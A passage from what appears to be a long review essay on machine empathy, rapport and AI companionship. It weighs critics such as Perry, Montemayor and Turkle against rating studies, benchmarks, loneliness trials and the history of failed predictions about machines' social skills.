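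The "immoral" half of the argument is partly about deception, since a person with dementia might believe that a machine cares. Montemayor and colleagues accept that AI could work as a kind of smart journal for patients who know they are using it. They still object to calling it empathy, because health systems short of money could use the word to lower expectations of human care. *Why care resists coding*, a more recent paper, adds that AI does not have a role in which a patient can hold it accountable. The paper attributes this and other limits to how developers and hospitals typically build and use current systems, which is a weaker claim than saying the limits are unavoidable in principle.

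### Perry's argument from effort

Perry's 2023 commentary was titled *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, sets out the reasoning again. Empathy is tiring, so people often avoid it and save it for those close to them. When someone gives you their time and emotional effort, you learn that you matter to them. You can't learn that from a chatbot's sympathy, because it takes the chatbot no such effort and it would respond just as warmly to anybody else.

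A small calculation shows why this is a serious argument. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an old friend still cares about you. She would write a long, thoughtful letter to 80% of the people she cares about and to 10% of the others. If you get such a letter, the chance that she cares rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. A chatbot would write the letter to everyone who asked, so receiving one leaves your estimate at 50%. Better writing wouldn't change that, so no improvement in LLMs could refute this part of the argument.

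The argument applies better to friends than to professionals. A nurse has a duty to be kind to all her patients, so each of them can infer less about their own importance from her kindness, although she could still choose to do the minimum. Rubin and colleagues expect AI to serve patients who mainly want coping skills better than those who want human connection. They note that people call crisis helplines mainly to have someone to talk to. They call most of their proposal theoretical and say that AI lacks emotional empathy "at least in its current form", which is more cautious than Perry's "never".

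### In praise of empathic AI

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues asked in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) whether AI's expressions of empathy do people good, leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. They argued that ChatGPT doesn't tire or avoid strangers, and their informal tests suggested that it doesn't favour one ethnic or religious group over another. People are often more willing to confide in a virtual agent than in a person because they worry less about being judged. In one experiment, confiding in a chatbot left people feeling as good as confiding in a human did.

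On this view, it is an advantage that replying is no burden to an AI. Few people have a friend they could wake every night, but, as Desmond Ong, a psychologist who studies AI-generated empathy, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, "I can text an AI at 2 a.m."

Inzlicht and colleagues call it "an open empirical question" whether people feel most cared for when someone makes an effort, as Perry proposes. They also warn that people who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' limited patience disappointing, and that an AI that sympathises with everything could encourage someone who is exploiting a partner. They insist that users must know when sympathy comes from a machine, which rules out relying on the many studies in which raters did not know.

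### What raters prefer

Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared answers from verified doctors on Reddit's medical advice forum with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Licensed health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers higher for quality and empathy. The people who had asked the questions did not rate the answers. Doctors answering strangers on a forum have little reason to write at length, so the comparison is weak evidence of how doctors talk to their own patients.

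Later studies mostly agree with the result. Howcroft and colleagues put the chatbots' average lead over clinicians at 0.87. Howick, one of Howcroft's co-authors, explained the lead in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025) by saying that "we've turned doctors into robots". If he is right, part of the lead reflects how health systems make clinicians work, and doctors with more time might do better.

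*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider research on messages of emotional support. Its co-authors include Perry and Inzlicht, who disagree about what the ratings mean but agree that they are real. All 19 effects in the review's meta-analysis favoured AI, with an average effect size of 0.54. This means that an AI reply would be rated higher than a human one in about 65% of random pairings. AI replies have even been rated higher than those of trained crisis responders.

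### A template for sympathy

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, broke replies to Reddit posts down into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, giving advice or describing one's own experience. The replies written by LLMs mostly used the same few tactics in much the same order.

1. The model may open with an expression of feeling.
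2. It restates the person's situation and validates their feelings, in either order and sometimes several times.
3. It may add more sympathy or some encouragement.
4. It gives advice and information, often tied back to the person's situation.
5. It returns to reassurance or suggests another way of seeing the problem.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5, then finishes with more advice or information.

A shorter reply that stopped at step 4 or 5 also counted as a match. In one example, a person's rage over a computer game had led to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo began "I'm really sorry to hear that", restated the person's rage and said it was understandable to feel passionate about something they enjoyed. It then gave six numbered pieces of advice, from time limits to therapy, and reminded the person along the way that losing is part of learning.

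| Writer | Replies that fit the template |
|---|---|
| **First set** | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90% |
| Paid writers with a psychology background | 40% |
| **Second set** | |
| GPT-4o | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% |
| Qwen3 | 60% |
| Top-rated comments by Reddit users | 6% |

The researchers built the template to fit the first set, so the second set is the fairer test. The paid writers' replies fit the template far more often than the Reddit users' replies did, perhaps because training in psychology teaches people to write this way. The models may have learned the pattern partly from people with that training.

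Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains why people like AI replies, although they did not test whether following it raises a reply's rating. The template is also a reason to distrust ratings of single messages. Someone who reads one reply may find it thoughtful, but a person who confides in the same chatbot every week will probably start to notice the template.

The finding gives some support to Montemayor and colleagues, who say that empathy concerns a particular person in a particular situation rather than how people feel in general. Nearly all the models' replies restated details of what the person had written, but the models adapted the form of the reply very little. In the first set, only 1% to 11% of their replies asked questions, and a patient who wants someone to be curious about them would notice how rarely the models asked. The models never described experiences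 of their own, whereas 68% of the Reddit comments did, but a chatbot that told such a story would be lying.

### Longer conversations and hostile ones

*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark that compares how people and LLMs reply in emotional-support conversations. It uses 300 dialogues, each of which stops when the supporter has to respond. For each dialogue, 16 LLMs and three people from a pool of 12, which included clinicians, wrote the next message. All of them had instructions to write one to three sentences, so the models could not win simply by writing much more. Raters then chose between pairs of replies without knowing who had written them.

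They preferred the LLM's reply 46.8% of the time and the human's 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the LLMs won 57% of the comparisons, a smaller lead than in Ong and colleagues' review. The models differed widely. Eight LLMs ranked above the best human replies and eight below, with GPT-5 at the top and an old Llama model at the bottom. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, so the ranking probably understates what the best current models can do.

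In 20 of the dialogues, the researchers had rewritten the distressed person's messages to sound angry or suspicious of help. The leading LLMs only matched people in these dialogues. Human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models kept offering the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked with friendlier people. Montemayor and colleagues would expect a real motive to help to matter in unusual cases like these. But 20 dialogues are too few to settle much, and matching people is hardly evidence that computers cannot do the task.

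The health-care company Hippocratic AI helped create the *HEART* benchmark, and its own model came second. *HEART* also measures only how empathic a reply sounds to an onlooker, so a clumsy reply containing a hard truth might be rated lower than another reply even if it helped the person more.

### Learning empathy from a model

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could learn from LLMs to write better replies, in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. In their experiment, 968 Americans each had three typed conversations with an LLM playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job. Some received personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some had both, and the rest had neither.

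The AI coach raised participants' overall scores by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the videos and 1.26 for both together. Participants asked more questions, acknowledged feelings more and gave less unwanted advice. They did not start to sound like chatbots, since the template's opening sequence appeared in about one conversation in eight and did not become more common with coaching.

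Other LLMs did the scoring, but their ranking closely matched that of 150 people who compared pairs of conversations. This makes it less likely that the scores were skewed towards habits that LLMs rate highly. A stronger reason for caution is that the participants were comforting a machine, and nobody tested whether they went on to comfort their friends any better.

Participants' scores on questionnaires about their own empathy explained less than 0.5% of the differences in their performance. They reported having shown understanding well in 87% of the conversations, but the LLM judges agreed about only 9%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that feeling empathy and expressing it are different abilities. This makes it less surprising that a system with no known feelings can write a comforting message, and it weakens the idea that a clinician's emotions will by themselves guide a good response.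 Those emotions may still be useful, because feeling for somebody may give a person the reason to write at all.

### The same words with a different label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of a message's wording from the effect of being told who wrote it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when told that a message came from AI.

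*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,282 people, on how labelling a reply as human or AI affects the value people place on its empathy. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* describes how the first experiment worked.

1. A participant described a recent emotional experience.
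2. The researchers told some participants that an AI was writing a response, and told others that another participant was.
3. Everyone waited 60 seconds.
4. Everyone received a response that an AI had written for their particular experience.

In BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), participants rated replies to their own troubles, which avoids a major weakness of the earlier studies. Those who believed a person had written their reply found it more supportive and more caring. Since AI had written all the replies, better human writing cannot explain the difference.

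The third study varied the kind of empathy. According to a summary by D3, a Harvard research institute, the label made almost no difference when the reply mainly showed that the writer understood the situation, but it mattered more when the reply expressed shared feeling or a wish to help. In another part of the research, participants were "willing to wait a substantial amount of time" for a human response.

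Labeling a reply as AI-written can lower its ratings and still leave it rated above human replies. Joshua Wenger and colleagues ran four studies, published in January 2026, in which people chose whether to receive empathy from a person or from ChatGPT. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox*, but the AI's replies scored higher for empathy and for making people feel heard, even though people knew the source. *Do people want empathy from AI?* explains that participants received a reply from the source they had chosen. People who already liked AI would have been more likely to choose it, which may explain part of its higher score.

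### Does the label effect prove Perry right?

If Perry is right, people should value the same words less when they believe that nobody made an effort to write them. The 2025 experiments, which she co-authored, found this pattern. The third study supports her argument especially well, because a general dislike of computers should also have lowered the ratings of replies that merely showed understanding. Instead, the label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feelings or care, which she says AI cannot offer.

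But people who wrongly thought a human had written their reply felt more cared for, although nobody had made any effort for them. Their comfort came from their belief about the writer. Perry could answer that a forged banknote also works until somebody notices, and only because real banknotes exist. If people began to suspect AI behind every caring message, messages from real friends might lose value too.

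The label effect could also be a preference that fades. Inzlicht and colleagues cite evidence that people become more open to advice from AI as they have good experiences with it, and around four in ten of Wenger's participants already chose the AI. Nobody has yet followed the same people for years to see whether the effect shrinks. If it did shrink, Perry would still be right that a chatbot sacrifices nothing by being kind, but wrong that people need that sacrifice to feel comforted.

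A more direct test would keep the writer human and vary the effort. Researchers could tell some participants that a stranger had spent twenty minutes on a reply, and others that the stranger had pasted in a stock message. If effort explains the label effect, people should mark down the pasted message about as much as one labelled "AI". If they rate it almost as highly as the carefully written one, the label effect must come from something else, such as a belief that machines can't understand grief.

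The evidence so far affects the separate premises very differently.

| Premise | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| AI can be good at recognising feelings (both arguments) | Supported for text |
| Choosing a fitting reply takes emotions and a motive to help (Montemayor and colleagues) | Contradicted for written replies, less clearly for hostile conversations |
| Patients benefit only if they sense that a clinician is worried for them (Montemayor and colleagues) | Contradicted for some symptoms of anxiety and depression. Hardly tested for disclosure, taking medicine or coping with a diagnosis |
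| AI has no feelings and does not care (both) | Untouched by any rating |
| A chatbot's sympathy does not single anyone out (Perry) | Untouched, and true of a chatbot that would comfort anyone who asked |
| People value sympathy less if they think AI wrote it (Perry) | Supported, although the effect may change |
| Calling AI empathic will erode expectations of human care (Montemayor and colleagues) | Untested |

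The third premise matters most to patients. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) names mental health therapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness as cases where feeling cared for is associated with better health. A hospital could test the premise by randomly assigning people with a new long-term prescription to regular messages from either a nurse or a clearly labelled chatbot, then checking after a year who was still taking the medicine. If the chatbot's patients did as well, it would be hard to argue that this benefit depends on a human being who worries about them. If they did worse despite rating the messages highly, that would support Montemayor and colleagues' argument, which currently lacks such evidence.

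## Rapport and attachment

Rapport needs an exchange, whereas a single message can seem empathic. Psychologists usually describe rapport as a mixture of warmth, mutual attention and coordination, such as adopting the same posture or nodding in time with the other person's speech. Researchers measure it mainly by asking people afterwards whether they agree with statements such as "I felt I had a connection with the listener", which comes from *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007). They also measure how smoothly the conversation runs, for example by counting how often a speaker says "um". To measure closeness, a related feeling, they often show people pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees and ask which pair best represents them and their partner.

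These measures, like questionnaires on the therapeutic alliance, cover only one person's side of the exchange. The best-known critic of machine companionship is concerned with the other side.

### Turkle's objection

Sherry Turkle, a professor at MIT, has studied how people relate to computers since the 1970s. In Scientific American's *Social Technologies Are Making Us Less Social*, she recalled that people used to accept that simulated thinking might be thinking, but insisted that "simulated feeling was not feeling" and simulated love was never love. Turkle still holds this view, but she said this attitude had "gone away". People told her they would happily talk to Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, if it could fool them a little better.

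Turkle argued in a 2018 New York Times essay, *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy*, that a machine can discuss your mother or your lover but has never had either and feels nothing of the love or loss you describe. People still act as though the relationship were mutual. She called such relationships an "empathic dead end" and warned that children who relate too much to these machines will lose the ability to empathize.

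Turkle expected people to seek companionship from machines, although her essay's title sounds like a prediction that they won't become attached to them. MIT News summarised the essay as saying that machines will never be able to replace humans as compassionate companions. But Turkle described a 16-year-old girl who liked the idea of a computer companion because people had disappointed her, and she thought the case for robots was shifting from "better than nothing" to "better than anything". The popularity of companion chatbots therefore supports her prediction. Her "never" is a judgement of what the bond is worth, and it depends on an inner-state claim, that the machine feels nothing.

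Someone fond of a chatbot could reply that they value the bond for what it does for them. Researchers can study those effects and test the warning about children.

### A character that nods

Gratch and colleagues built the Rapport Agent, an animated character that listened while someone told a story. A camera followed the speaker's head, and a microphone picked up the pitch and loudness of their voice. The character nodded at certain changes in the voice, such as a drop in pitch, and copied the speaker's nods and shifts of posture. It couldn't understand what the speaker said, and it had no facial expressions.

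In a test of the Rapport Agent, people watched two short films about sexual harassment at work and described them to a listener. Some spoke to a person face to face. The others saw a character on a large screen and believed it was relaying a real listener's movements. This was true for one group. For a second group, the agent controlled the character. A third group saw a replay of movements the agent had made for an earlier speaker, so the character nodded about as often but at the wrong moments.

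| Listener | Rapport, 0 to 8 | Trustworthiness, 0 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, face to face | 5.53 | 4.89 |
| Character with well-timed nods (Rapport Agent) | 5.04 | 3.65 |
| Character with badly timed nods | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Character copying a real listener's head and posture | 4.46 | 4.40 |

The researchers concluded that the Rapport Agent was as effective as human listeners at creating rapport. That is too strong, because each group had only 20 to 24 speakers and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point. The same reasoning would also make the character with badly timed nods as good as a person. Timing had a clearer effect on how people spoke. In twelve matched pairs, speakers used an average of about 16 fillers such as "um" with the badly timed character and 8 with the Rapport Agent. Speakers also trusted the Rapport Agent significantly less than a person,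 although they thought a person was behind it.

Even so, people reported a fair amount of rapport after talking for about two minutes to a program that didn't understand what they were saying. So brief rapport doesn't require understanding, at least when the speaker assumes that someone understands. Understanding probably matters more when speakers tell their own stories. Gratch and colleagues cite evidence that people telling emotional stories about themselves expect reactions to the important moments and struggle without them. An LLM can react to those moments, although in typed chat it can't use gestures such as nodding.

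### Confiding in an invented student

Psychologists' standard method for making two strangers feel close is the Fast Friends Procedure, in which the pair take turns answering increasingly personal questions. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used a typed version with 492 university students in Germany. After answering each of eight questions, students read a partner's answer to the same question. Some made small talk, while others had "deep talk" about subjects such as their most treasured memory.

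The partners' answers were prepared before the experiment began. Half came from six real students who had answered the questions in a laboratory, and half from six fictional students that PaLM 2, a Google LLM, had generated in February 2024. The website added short delays to make the exchange seem live.

Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would feel closer to human partners than to an AI, especially after deep talk, because many people consider emotion uniquely human. But among students who believed their partner was human, closeness after deep talk averaged 4.48 on a nine-step scale with the AI and 3.85 with a person. The effect size was about 0.36, which means that a student with an AI partner would feel closer than one with a human partner in about 60% of random pairings. After small talk, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

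The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and students felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because a stranger might react badly or misuse what they hear, risks that an AI doesn't face. But PaLM 2 had nothing of its own to disclose and had made up the treasured memories, a good example of what Turkle calls "the realm of the as-if".

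Other students were told at the start that their partner was an AI, which was untrue for half of them. They wrote shorter answers and felt less close to their partner at the end, scoring 3.72 compared with 4.17 for students who believed their partner was human. But their closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange, compared with 1.2 points in the other group. *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025) describes an experiment where an LLM wrote all the replies, and believing that they came from a person made no significant difference to closeness or romantic interest. Believing that a partner is a machine may therefore make people feel less close to it, but it doesn't stop closeness from developing.

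Neither kind of partner could respond to anything the student had said in these conversations, so the experiment tested whether disclosure creates closeness and left out the coordination that is part of rapport. The six human partners had also written their answers in only about 90 seconds each, and people trying to make a friend might have done better. But PaLM 2 is a very old model by now, and its only instruction was one sentence asking it to invent six students and answer for them.

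### Who has an AI companion?

Some chatbots are designed for friendship or romance. Replika, one of the best known, had 2.5 million active users by 2024, according to De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, and about half of its users had a romantic relationship with it. Replika's advertising attributed an inner state to the app, saying that it was there to make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you".

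Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion also had a close friend. Opinions of the companions varied widely by country. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

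In an 11-country survey by the organisation Young Life, more than a third of adolescents and young adults had an AI companion. Most of them found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Estimates depend on the question asked. A 2025 survey found that about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, which would include those who tried one once.

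Gallup also found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. This does not show that the AI made them lonely, as Gallup's researchers said. Suppose 100 of 300 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others try an AI companion that has no effect on them. Of the 100 users, 50 are lonely, compared with 50 of the 200 non-users, so users are twice as likely to be lonely.

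### An evening, a week, a month

Experiments are better evidence of cause, and their short-term results are good. De Freitas and colleagues compared talking to an AI companion with talking to a person, watching videos and doing nothing. The AI reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. People had underestimated how much it would help. In a second experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week, and further experiments suggested that it helped mainly because users felt heard.

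Feeling less lonely after each chat may not make someone less lonely over a month. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

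OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial in 2025. According to Cave's *Do AI companions help with loneliness?*, a company blog post, the heaviest daily users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Participants largely decided for themselves how much to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The result therefore doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, though people often quote it as proof.

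### What happens over a year

The most detailed long-term evidence comes from Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters, mentors or romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 of its American users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About three quarters of the 439 were still using chatbots. Among these continuing users, the share who described a chatbot as a supportive companion rose from 40% to 42%. Half of the original group had used the service for more than a year when the study began, so some people evidently keep up such companionship for two years or more.

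But people can keep using the service without staying attached to one character. Everyone in the study had already talked to at least three characters when they joined. Nearly two thirds of the original group also dropped out of the study, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. The girl in Turkle's essay liked the idea that a robot wouldn't have "the mind to walk away", but the company that runs a chatbot can change its personality or shut it down.

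Zhang and colleagues also found that people who remained more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The links were weak, and they measured time with others only in the second survey, so some participants may have lost touch with friends before turning to chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Zhang and colleagues cite it among studies that link AI companionship to loneliness or other social problems, but it was also observational.

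*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a randomized experiment, though one that was mostly not about companionship. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks later. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which may have influenced their answers.

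Only about 3% of these users' conversations with ChatGPT concerned relationships or personal reflection, so attachment to the chatbot is unlikely to explain the result. Some participants said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI. A chatbot can apparently reduce people's contact with others slightly just by being useful. A companion chatbot might reduce it more, because it also replaces conversation, or less, if its users would otherwise have been alone. A year-long randomised trial of companion chatbots would help to settle this, but nobody has run one yet.

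Some claims about lasting bonds cannot be tested for many years. The Imagining the Digital Future Center, which collects experts' forecasts, quotes the computer scientist Henning Schulzrinne asking "who will proudly look back on a 25-year marriage with a bot?" LLM companions are only a few years old, so nobody can have had such a marriage. Other experts in the same collection expect many people to prefer AI partners. The long-term studies also have not tested Turkle's warning about children, since Zhang and colleagues' participants were all adults.

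Her point about reciprocity matters in practice, whatever a machine feels. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends time with a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses company too. A user could be content with an AI companion while somebody else became lonelier, and surveys of users alone would not detect that loneliness.

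## Why the arguments failed and which parts held

Most of the famous claims about machines and social skill include a prediction that failed, at least for text, and another part that has held up. The table lists one claim from each of the eight debates.

| Claim | Reason given | What happened | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson, 1949: a machine without feelings will soon give itself away in company | Hormones and emotion affect everything an animal does | LLMs passed as people in typed chats | Nobody has shown that a machine feels anything |
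| Weizenbaum, 1976: helping with emotional problems requires sharing the experience | Understanding comes through "empathic recognition" | Chatbots eased mild and moderate symptoms | His moral objection to machine therapists |
| Stock, 1996: full humour must wait for the rest of AI | Jokes draw on knowledge of the whole world | LLMs wrote short jokes that people liked | Machines did need broad knowledge |
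| Frey and Osborne, 2013: social intelligence will resist automation for a decade or two | People can't put common sense into words for a programmer | LLMs picked up much of it from text | Work done in person |
| Eckersley, 2014: software will not detect sarcasm | Computers can't grasp the nuances of language | The best LLM in one test beat native speakers on sitcom irony | Small models often miss it, and LLMs seldom ask what someone meant |
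| Labour forecasters, 2003 to 2013: persuasion will protect jobs | Few programs could argue persuasively | LLMs beat champion debaters by text | Bargaining, and perhaps persuasion in person |
| Montemayor and colleagues, 2021: AI can't give patients the empathy they need | It has no emotions to guide its attention and no motive to help | Raters preferred AI replies | Some patients may need a person who worries about them |
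| Turkle, 2018: there will never be an age of artificial intimacy | A machine has never loved or lost anyone | People became attached to chatbots, as she had expected | The affection may run only one way |

Six of these claims included predictions about computers' performance that have proved wrong for text. Stock's prediction is harder to judge, because LLMs became funny before anyone had solved the rest of AI, but only after learning about almost everything else. Turkle's prediction about people came true. Four arguments cover nearly all the reasons given for these claims.

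### No machine does this now

1. No machine built so far has this skill.
2. Whatever all machines so far have lacked, machines in general must lack.
3. Therefore no machine will ever have it.

The first premise was usually true when people used it, but the second was wrong. Turing thought human inventions and customs were poor material for this kind of generalisation, since "a very large part of space-time must be investigated" before it becomes reliable. He also had a more technical reason to reject it, which is that digital computers are universal. With enough storage and speed, a digital computer can imitate any other machine that works in separate steps by running a different program. A hundred failed programs therefore show little about what the same computer would do with another one.

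*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a very sceptical forecast, accepts this point. It compares the sceptic to someone who has walked forest paths for decades and found every one blocked by boulders, though someone could still find an open one.

The argument survives in a narrower form, as a claim about the machines of its time. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree pointed out in 1949 that this did not rule out a later machine that could learn, and Turing agreed with him. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Brooks similarly wrote that programs that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He was right about those programs,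 though current chatbots accept photographs and answer such questions easily.

### Nobody can state the rules

1. People can't state the rules they follow when they joke, persuade or comfort someone.
2. A computer can do only what somebody has written down as rules.
3. Therefore no computer can do these things.

Economists call the first premise Polanyi's paradox, a name Autor gave it in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He quoted Polanyi's remark that a driver's skill "cannot be replaced by a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar", but he already saw a way round the problem in building machines that learn from human examples. Ten years later, in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor listed making a persuasive argument and telling a joke among the things people do without knowing how. He wrote that AI learns such things by example,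 much as a child learns to ride a bicycle without studying gyroscopes. Autor, who had helped make the argument influential, had thus given up its second premise.

Shannon had seen the weak point much earlier. In the 1961 discussion where he said that nobody could describe the brain in full, he also suggested building a different kind of computer, and his description of it fits neural networks well. In Muehlhauser's transcription, no single part of this computer would do a simple, easily described job, and only groups of parts would perform a recognisable function.

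The first premise has held up well. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), LLMs studied experts' conversations and wrote down the know-how in them. Replies based on these notes were better than replies based on the experts' own written accounts of their know-how, and the notes also helped to teach novices. So the experts did know more than they could tell, but an LLM could recover some of the rest from what they had said while working.

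Some researchers have kept the argument and changed the second premise. Simić, Olarte Martinez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, point out that LLMs depend on language and that much human knowledge has never been written down. They name funny writing, sarcasm detection and crocheting as "inherently elusive" skills. But a text can be useful for learning a rule it never states, as long as it shows people following the rule, or breaking it and annoying someone. Letters between friends rarely explain tact, but they contain many examples of it. Crocheting supports their point better, because a written pattern records the stitches but not how tightly to hold the yarn.

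The idea of unstated knowledge also still appears in labour forecasts. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) rates how much of it each task needs, but its scale mostly measures seniority. Tasks for people with long training and experience are at the top, and tasks that entry-level workers can do by following clear procedures are at the bottom. Polanyi's idea covers far more than professional experience, including a four-year-old's ability to tell that her mother is cross without knowing how she can tell.

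### Machines have no feelings

1. Comforting someone requires feelings.
2. Machines have no feelings.
3. Therefore machines can't comfort anyone.

People have made the same argument about jokes, friendship and therapy. The second premise is unsettled, but the problem is with the first, because "comforting" has two meanings. If it means making a person feel better, the therapy trials and the studies of supportive messages show that the premise is false. If it means sharing the person's grief, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't predict how the person will feel. The argument sounds convincing when someone accepts the premise about sharing grief but takes the conclusion to be about making people feel better.

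Jefferson and Montemayor and colleagues made a better argument, that feelings are a cause of good performance. On their view, a being without emotions will pay attention to the wrong things and make visible mistakes. This could have turned out to be true, but the prediction has held up poorly for text, probably because LLMs learned from the writing of people who did have feelings. Grief had already affected what bereaved people wrote about and how their friends replied, so a model could learn those patterns without feeling grief itself.

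The argument does hold when part of what someone wants is for another person to share their feeling. A widow may hope that her late husband's brother misses him too. If the brother feels nothing and has a chatbot write "I miss him every day", she hasn't got what she wanted, even if the message comforts her and she never finds out. But a nervous passenger who just wants to calm down before a flight gets what he wants whether a person or a machine calms him.

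Most people who ask for sympathy probably want both understanding and shared feeling. The experiments with labels support this, because telling people that an AI had written a reply mattered more when the reply expressed shared feeling than when it showed understanding. Whether this argument applies to a particular service therefore depends on what its users want from it. Someone who phones a bank about a lost card, for example, is unlikely to want shared feeling.

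### Evolution made social skill complex

1. Evolution refined social skill over millions of years, whereas people have reasoned abstractly for only a few thousand.
2. The longer evolution has worked on a skill, the harder it is for engineers to reproduce.
3. Therefore machines will master abstract reasoning long before social skill.

Deming put this argument in a footnote to his NBER paper, crediting the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec thought dealing with people and controlling our bodies feel effortless because evolution has had so long to improve these skills, while abstract thought feels hard because it is new. Deming used this argument alongside the one from unstated rules, and wrote that social interaction had "(at least so far)" been extremely difficult to automate. According to NBER's short summary of the paper, social skill evolved over "thousands of years". If that were right,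 social skill would be no older than abstract thought, and the argument would fail.

Moravec's idea explains some surprises. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. Computers were already doing mathematics that only very impressive people could do, so the organizers had no reason to suspect that ordinary English would be much harder, but it took several decades longer. Seeing and moving also proved much harder than chess.

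The second premise holds only if engineers have to rebuild a skill from the bottom up, as evolution did. LLM developers instead trained a network on what people had produced using the skill. With that method, how long ago a skill evolved matters less than how much of it people have recorded. People have written down a great many arguments, jokes and apologies, but nobody has a comparable record of what fingertips feel when they lift a wet plate.

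Social skill therefore has two parts. Machines learned the written part before anyone had built a robot that could do a restaurant dishwasher's job. Moravec's ordering may still prove right for the other part, which includes touch, posture and noticing that someone in a meeting has gone quiet. But cameras and microphones record posture and voices, so machines could also learn this part sooner than its evolutionary age suggests.

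### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Defenders of AI often complain that critics set a test, see a machine pass it and then say the test never mattered. Dreyfus fits this complaint fairly well. In 1965 he wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers and that in the long run researchers would have to think about "non-digital automata". He later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues, who otherwise admire the 1965 report, reply that "there is no reason to pay attention to later re-interpretations".

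Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably, as meaning only computers that run hand-written rules, and other writers of the time used such terms just as narrowly. This reading fits many of Dreyfus's individual criticisms, but it fits less well with his advice to look beyond digital machines, since LLMs run on digital machines. On that point, he seems to have changed the standard afterwards.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer program could pass for a Chinese speaker without understanding Chinese. He imagined sitting in a locked room and following written instructions to answer messages in Chinese, a language he couldn't read. His replies would be the same as the program's, but he would still understand no Chinese. Many philosophers reject the argument, but Searle never predicted that the replies would be bad. He said explicitly that a computer with all the behaviour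 of a human being would still lack understanding. Better chatbots therefore don't refute him, just as better computer-written sonnets don't meet Jefferson's 1949 demand that a machine feel emotion.

Armstrong and colleagues drew a testable prediction from Searle's view. If brains understand and programs don't, and if understanding makes it easier to behave as though one understands, a team building with brain-like parts should pass the Turing test before a team writing ordinary software. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. LLMs don't fit either description neatly, but they run on standard chips, so the prediction now looks less likely to be right.

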